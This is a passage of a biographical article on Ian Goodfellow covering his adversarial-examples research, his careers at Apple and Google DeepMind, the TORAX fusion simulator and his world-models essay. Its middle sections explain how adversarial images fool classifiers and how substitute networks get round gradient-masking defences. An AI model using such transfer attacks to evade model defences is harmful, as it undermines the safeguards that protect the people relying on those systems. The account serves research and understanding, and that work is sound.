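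The first term is the error on the original image, and the second is the error on its adversarial version, which keeps the same label. The program makes new adversarial versions at every step so they target the network's current weights.

The table shows the share of MNIST test images that maxout networks misread. All of them also used dropout.

| Test images | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
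|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, original network | 0.94% | 0.84% |
| Ordinary images, larger network | 1.14% | 0.78% |
| Adversarial images, ε = 0.25 | 89.4% | 17.9% |

The group also changed the rule for when to stop training. The larger network's error rate, averaged over five training runs, was 0.78%, the best reported on MNIST without using the layout of the pixels. A deep Boltzmann machine with dropout had already reached 0.79%, so the difference could easily be chance.

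The improvement on adversarial images was much larger. A network trained with random shifts of the same size still misclassified 86.2% of them. But the adversarially trained network remained overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the adversarial images it misclassified. It also resisted only the single-step attack, which takes little computation. Goodfellow acknowledged in the 2018 keynote that attacks using more computation could still break it.

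### Disagreement about the cause

The main challenge to the linear explanation came from Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that when an image has more pixels, the ordinary score grows along with the effect of the attack. In the example above, 40,000 inputs would raise the shift from 50 to 200, but would also make the score about four times as large. When they tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were just as visible as before.

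They also built a task in which linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was entirely black or entirely white. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so the only way to change its answer was to recolour the right half, which a person would notice. Linear behaviour alone is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples.

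Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. A classifier can separate the real images correctly while its boundary tilts so that it passes very close to them. For example, suppose a classifier has two inputs and the second is 0 in every real image. It computes

score = first input − 0.5 + 50 × second input

and answers "yes" if the score is positive. If the first input is always 0 or 1, the classifier is right about every real image. But when the first input is 0, raising the second from 0 to 0.011 changes the score from −0.5 to 0.05, and the answer changes to "yes". In their experiments with linear classifiers, penalising large weights during training prevented the strongest adversarial examples. Goodfellow said in 2018 that a strong enough penalty does make a model robust, but also makes it noticeably worse on ordinary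 images.

The objections weaken the claim that linearity and a large number of inputs are enough to explain adversarial examples, but the fast gradient sign method works on deep networks whatever the full explanation is. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* found that no explanation was universally accepted. Rando, Zhang and colleagues wrote in their 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, that researchers still did not fully understand the cause. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gets 93.6% of ordinary images right but only 75.28% under a standard set of attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range.

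### Why he saw a safety problem

In December 2016 Goodfellow and the security researcher Nicolas Papernot started a blog about security and privacy in machine learning. They also created cleverhans, an open-source library for testing models against known attacks. The name comes from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. Goodfellow thought machine learning models often got the right answer for the wrong reason too.

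The first post, *Breaking things is easy* (2016), explained why the subject had become important. When models often made mistakes, nobody was surprised that an attacker could cause one. By 2016 they could outperform people on some tasks with ordinary inputs, but even a simple attack could make them fail badly. Researchers had also shown that attacks could work on physical objects. Goodfellow and colleagues at Google printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, and the photographs still fooled a classifier, which labelled a washer as a safe. Another group used coloured glasses to defeat face recognition.

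Goodfellow also saw this research as preparation for more advanced AI. In an interview with Ariel Conn for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, he said that it offered "a concrete path to study some of the really hard AI control problems" (Conn's *Transcript* (2017)). The control problem is how to make AI systems, including ones more intelligent than people, do what their designers intend. The OpenAI post argued that adversarial examples already showed this problem in simple systems, and that researchers could work on them immediately. The connection is limited, because an adversarial example needs an attacker, while an advanced system might behave badly without one.

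However, when Conn asked what worried him most, Goodfellow said he feared that automation would enormously benefit a small number of people while millions lost their jobs. He hoped society would find a way to share the gains.

### Why defences kept failing

In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot explained a common way for defences to fail, which they called gradient masking. If a classifier reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", an attacker can make small changes to the image and see which ones raise the probability of "cat". If the classifier reports only "airplane", the attacker loses those clues, but every image that fooled the classifier before still does. The attacker can train a substitute network that reports probabilities, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original.

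Adversarial training accidentally masked gradients, as did defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities. Both made direct attacks harder, but examples transferred from another network often still worked. Goodfellow and Papernot compared the situation to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which each defence closes one weakness and leaves others open. They said defence was hard because a model has to give good answers for every possible input, not only typical ones, and because there was no theory that could prove a defence would stop all attacks.

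They did not know whether a complete defence was possible, but they saw cryptography and differential privacy as hopeful examples of areas where defenders can have the advantage. Differential privacy adds randomness to guarantee mathematically that a trained model reveals very little about any one person's data, however much an attacker knows. Goodfellow worked with Papernot, Martín Abadi, Kunal Talwar and Úlfar Erlingsson on some of the first methods for training neural networks with this guarantee.

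By 2018 Goodfellow was disappointed with research on defences. Most of it used a test he had helped to popularise, in which the attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount and the altered image keeps its original label. The test is convenient because nobody has to label the new images, but he called it a "toy game" and said that real attackers would not respect the limit. He had photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model tagged the photo only as "material". He counted it as an adversarial example, even though he had not altered the image, because he had deliberately looked for something that would fool the model. A real attacker can also find one such input and keep reusing it, so high average accuracy offers little protection.

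He had hoped that a simple improvement would solve the toy game and also help against more realistic attacks. Instead, the best defences came from training directly against the attacks used in the test, and they failed when the limits on the attacker changed. For example, a model that resisted small changes to every pixel could still fail when the limit applied to the total change.

These defences also made models less accurate on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow calculated that adversarial logit pairing, then the leading defence on ImageNet, was worth using only if attackers supplied more than about 7.1% of the inputs. Even this estimate assumed that nobody would find a stronger attack. He recommended that researchers study more realistic attacks and problems other than vision. ML Anthology's *Goodfellow, Ian* lists a later paper of his, from 2019, on adversarial recordings that fool speech recognition.

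### The textbook and a conference

In 2016, MIT Press published *Deep Learning*, the textbook that Goodfellow had begun in Montréal with Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. The RSA Conference calls it the first major textbook on the subject. The first of its three parts teaches the necessary mathematics and the basics of machine learning, the second covers established kinds of neural network, and the third covers research topics, including generative models. The authors made the full text free to read online.

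While at OpenAI in 2016, Goodfellow started the Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning, where participants choose the topics and lead the discussions. He continued to run it after he returned to Google, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute. According to Wikipedia, he also wrote the deep learning chapter for the 2020 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard general textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

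### Honours

MIT Technology Review named Goodfellow one of its 35 Innovators Under 35 in 2017 because he had "invented a way for neural networks to get better by working together" (quoted in Robohub, 2017), a reference to GANs.

In 2019 Foreign Policy named him one of its Global Thinkers, a list that its *Editor's Note* (2019) said honoured "thinkers and doers who had a profound impact on the planet". Fortune included him in its 40 Under 40 the same year, after he had moved to Apple. It described him as one of the youngest and most respected AI researchers in the world, and said his techniques had helped to produce more realistic synthetic voices and had made deepfake videos possible.

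## Apple, Google DeepMind and a new company, 2019 to 2026

### Director of machine learning at Apple

Goodfellow left Google in March 2019 and became director of machine learning in Apple's Special Projects Group. He supervised engineers working on autonomous technology, according to ITPro's *Apple executive rejoins Google over remote work policy*, which cited Bloomberg. The group's work included Apple's self-driving car project, which the company cancelled in 2024.

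Headlines about his departure often overstated his role, as in TechRadar's *Apple AI head quits over return to office policy*. Bove (2022) gave his correct title in the article, but under the headline *Apple's chief of machine learning quits over return-to-office policy*. Apple had around 1,000 directors among its 170,000 employees, so his post as a director was senior but well below the top. John Giannandrea, a senior vice president who had also come from Google, was in charge of AI.

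Apple says little about unreleased products, and Goodfellow published hardly any research from his time there, so outsiders cannot tell which systems his team built or how well they worked.

### The resignation

In spring 2022, after two years of remote work during the pandemic, Apple required its office staff to come in at least one day a week by 11 April, two by 2 May and three by 23 May. The employee group Apple Together published an open letter against the three-day rule. Days later, on 7 May, Zoë Schiffer of The Verge reported on Twitter that Goodfellow was leaving because of the policy. Some biographies date his resignation to April. He had been at Apple for about three years, though MacRumors reported four years in *Apple's Director of Machine Learning Resigns Due to Return to Office Work* (2022) and Tech.co reported three months in *Apple Director Resigns Over Company’s Return to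 Office Plans*.

The best evidence of his reasons for leaving is his note to staff, but the only widely quoted sentence is one in which he wrote that he strongly believed "more flexibility would have been the best policy for my team". iClarified's *Apple's Director of Machine Learning Leaves Company Over Return to Work Policy* (2022) reproduces Schiffer's tweet, which states in Schiffer's own words that he left because of the policy. MacRumors reported that the note gave the policy as part of the reason. Trusted Reviews' *Apple machine learning boss defects to Google over return-to-office policy* cites a Bloomberg source who described inflexible working rules as a major reason. HotHardware's *Top Apple Machine Learning Exec Resigns Over Strict Return To Office Policy* noted that there was no official explanation.

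The office policy was clearly important to his decision, but the reports do not show whether it was his only reason, or whether he objected mainly for himself or for the people he managed. He was the most senior employee known to have left over the policy.

In mid-May, about ten days after the news of Goodfellow's resignation, Apple postponed its deadline for staff to work in the office three days a week, but still expected them to come in two days a week. Apple attributed the delay to rising COVID-19 cases, and nothing in the reports connects it with Goodfellow.

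### DeepMind and the statement on extinction risk

The same week, Bloomberg reported that Goodfellow was joining DeepMind, the London-based AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. He would be an individual contributor, doing technical work without managing a team. Some coverage presented this as a move to a more flexible employer. Alphabet had approved most requests to work from home, but ITPro could not find out what DeepMind's own rules were.

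On 6 July 2022 Goodfellow announced that he had started as a research scientist in DeepMind's Deep Learning team, led by Oriol Vinyals. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, his old group, to form Google DeepMind.

In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk, as did Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no estimate of how likely extinction is and no proposals for preventing it, so we can't infer his views on either from his signature. Nor does signing it mean that he had stopped worrying about the effect of automation on jobs and inequality, which had been his main concern in 2017.

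### Simulating a fusion plasma

Goodfellow's best-documented work at DeepMind concerns nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into ions and electrons. If a hydrogen plasma stays hot and dense enough for long enough, its nuclei fuse and release energy. *TORAX* (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source program that predicts how the core of a tokamak plasma changes over time. Goodfellow was the second of fourteen authors.

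TORAX uses a standard simplification, calculating only how conditions vary from the centre of the plasma to its edge. The magnetic field lines in the core wind around nested, ring-shaped surfaces. Heat and particles travel very quickly along these lines, so conditions even out within each surface. The program tracks the ion and electron temperatures, the electron density and the magnetic flux, which depends on how the electric current is distributed.

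The program divides the distance from centre to edge into layers and keeps accounts for each one. Leaving out the geometry, the rule for a quantity x in one layer is

change in x per second = S − (Γ_out − Γ_in) / Δρ

S is what the layer gains from sources such as heating. Γ_in and Γ_out are the flows across its inner and outer boundaries, and Δρ is its width. Most of the flow runs from high values to low ones:

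Γ = −D × (outer value − inner value) / Δρ

D measures how easily heat or particles get across. (The full version has another term, for material that the plasma carries inwards or outwards.) Suppose three neighbouring layers have temperatures of 10, 8 and 5, with D = 0.1 and Δρ = 0.2. For the middle layer:

- Γ_in = −0.1 × (8 − 10) / 0.2 = 1
- Γ_out = −0.1 × (5 − 8) / 0.2 = 1.5
- Net loss = (1.5 − 1) / 0.2 = 2.5 per second

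If heating adds 3 per second, the layer warms by 0.5 per second.

The real calculation is much harder because turbulence makes D depend on the temperatures. When the temperature drops steeply enough from one layer to the next, turbulence sets in and heat escapes much faster. TORAX can estimate this effect with QLKNN, a set of neural networks that approximates the output of a slower physics program.

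### Why the simulator is differentiable

A differentiable program can compute derivatives, which measure how its results change when its inputs change slightly. The team wrote TORAX with JAX, a Google software library that computes derivatives automatically, much as backpropagation does for a neural network.

The derivatives help solve the equations. The flows during a time step depend on the temperatures at the end of it, which are not yet known. So the program starts with a guess for those temperatures, calculates how far they are from satisfying the equations, and uses the derivatives to improve the guess. If a layer's mismatch is 0.6, and each extra unit of temperature would reduce it by 2, the program raises the temperature by 0.3 and checks again. With 25 layers and four quantities, there are 100 unknowns and 100 equations, so the full table of derivatives has 10,000 entries. RAPTOR,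 an established simulator, also uses derivatives, but its developers had to program them by hand, which makes it difficult to add complicated new parts such as neural networks.

Derivatives can also help researchers plan an experiment. Suppose that a layer keeps 90% of its temperature from one step to the next and gains 0.2 for each unit of heating power p:

x_next = 0.9 × x_now + 0.2 × p

One extra unit of power, kept on throughout, raises the temperature by 0.2 after the first step and by 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.38 after the second. A planning program can calculate such effects through the whole experiment and adjust the heating schedule to produce the desired plasma, as training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. When the paper came out, TORAX could compute the derivatives for each step, but the team had not yet added the code to combine them across steps.

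### How fast and accurate it was

Conventional simulators can take hours or days when they use detailed physics. Citrin and colleagues timed TORAX simulating 80 seconds of the start-up phase of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. On a 48-core computer, the full solver described above took 22 seconds, after JAX had spent a one-off 15.6 seconds compiling the code. A simpler solver, which corrects its guess a fixed number of times without the table of derivatives, took 6.5 seconds with one correction. With ten, it took 8 seconds and reached the same answer as the full solver. All these runs were faster than real time, but they used two-second time steps. Following rapid changes in the plasma would require shorter steps and take longer.

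The team checked TORAX's accuracy by comparing it with RAPTOR. In a simulation with constant current and heating, the temperatures differed by up to about 2.5% before the temperatures and density settled, and the two programs' results differed by about 1% afterward. In a 300-second simulation where the current rose from 3 to 15 million amperes and then fell back, the temperatures differed by less than 5%.

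These checks are good evidence that TORAX solves its equations correctly, but much weaker evidence that it can predict a real plasma, because the paper does not compare TORAX's results with measurements from a tokamak. Both tests also held the equivalent of D constant, so they did not test the neural networks that estimate turbulence. The first version also left out some important physics, such as the energy a plasma loses as radiation.

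Other researchers have since used TORAX as a benchmark. *TokaGrad* (2026) describes a newer differentiable simulator whose results were consistent with TORAX's in a simplified test. TokaGrad also models the plasma's switch to a state in which it holds heat better, but its developers left this out of the test because TORAX had no equivalent model.

In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. SPARC is meant to release more energy from fusion than it takes to heat the plasma. The partners planned to use TORAX to try out ways of running the machine before its first experiments, and to develop AI systems that could control the plasma.

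### Leaving Google

Goodfellow was still posting about his work at DeepMind on 16 October 2025. According to Wikipedia, which gives no source, he left Google in 2025, which would place his departure in the last eleven weeks of the year. He had certainly left by June 2026, when his profile on X described him as co-founder of a stealth startup, a company that keeps its plans secret.

Outside his AI work, he is also the founding chairman of the Public Health Action Network.

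### The case for efficient world models

In March 2026 Goodfellow published the essay *Towards Efficient World Models* with Chris Manning, a Stanford computer scientist known for his work on language, and Fan-Yun Sun, a co-founder of the startup Moonlake. Goodfellow (2026) shared it on X and noted that he was an advisor to the company. The essay explains Moonlake's strategy, so it argues for a business as well as a scientific position.

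A world model predicts how an environment will change, especially in response to an action. A robot could use one to predict what will happen if it pulls a mug from the bottom of a pile. Many developers build world models by training video generators on huge amounts of footage. Manning, Goodfellow and Sun think this is inefficient. In extracts published with *Moonlake*, Latent Space's podcast interview with Manning and Sun, they point out that leading models still show solid objects floating in mid-air or passing through one another.

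They argue mainly that planning rarely needs a detailed picture. People who cannot see or hear well can do almost everything that others do. Even people with good eyesight process much of a scene only roughly, as a set of objects, and concentrate on what matters for the task. A short description, such as a car's tyres squealing as it takes a corner, is often enough to work out what might happen next. The authors conclude that world models should be designed mainly to track where things are over long periods and to get the consequences of actions right.

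A single colour video frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.8 million numbers, while six are enough for the position and velocity of a ball. If the ball rolls behind a sofa, a program that stores those six numbers still has the ball's position. A video generator has to retain information about the ball from earlier frames, and it may fail to do so.

Moonlake therefore starts from game engines, the software that tracks objects and physics in video games. It summarises this approach as "structure, not scale alone". AI agents build a world in the engine, and a video model can then make that world look realistic.

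### Would more video be enough?

Others argue instead that video models will learn all this by themselves, given enough data and computing power. They often cite "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into AI systems, only for simpler methods to overtake them as computers got faster. This happened in Goodfellow's own field when deep networks replaced computer vision systems that relied on hand-designed features, a change he had favoured in his thesis.

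Manning accepted in the interview that enough video might eventually solve the problem, but gave two reasons to doubt it. Ordinary footage does not record what actions people took, so a model has to infer them from the results, and nobody has shown that this works at scale. Video is also much less condensed than text. Words are already abstractions that people have found useful, whereas a video model has to discover such abstractions from pixels. Manning is betting that Moonlake can work with 100,000 times less data than a purely pixel-based approach.

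Sun denied that they were rejecting the bitter lesson. He said the purest way to follow it would be to train a single model to predict the raw bytes of every kind of file, but that this would take far too much computing power. Developers already choose more convenient representations, and the disagreement is about which one makes sense with today's computers.

Video-based systems are improving, however, and some are interactive. Google's Project Genie generates realistic environments and predicts how they respond to a user's actions, according to Fortune (2026). But Latent Space's hosts criticised Genie 3, Google's world model, because users could explore for no more than a minute and do little except move around.

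Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, favours a third approach. He agrees that predicting every pixel is wasteful, but wants the model to learn its own compact representation instead of using words and symbols that people invented. Investors have put roughly $1 billion into his company, AMI Labs, and a similar amount into World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li founded to work on understanding three-dimensional space.

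The case for structure is strongest for games and other simulated worlds, where the engine stores the exact state of every object. How well that case applies to robots is less clear. Two boxes that look identical can behave very differently when pushed if one is empty and the other is full of bricks. A game engine can represent the difference, but a robot has to find out which box is which. Manning also thinks good tests of world models are hard to design, which makes it hard to settle the argument by comparing results.

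### The unnamed startup

Goodfellow is an advisor to Moonlake. He also co-founded a company of his own, which his profile did not name, and his work with Moonlake is not evidence of what that company does.

Some websites wrongly identify it as Elorian, which develops AI that can reason about images, and call him its chief executive. The mistake may come from a post of 9 April 2026, in which Goodfellow wrote that his "former Brain colleague" Andrew Dai had just launched the company. Dai and two co-founders started it with $55 million in funding, at a valuation of $300 million, according to Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026).

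Discovery Loop, another company with links to his past, is developing AI to solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering. Vinyals, his former team leader, founded it with Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, all from Google. BNN Bloomberg's report of December 2026 on the company's first funding round, worth $1.2 billion, does not mention Goodfellow. Dean announced the move in August 2026, at least two months after Goodfellow's profile first mentioned a startup, so the two companies are probably separate.
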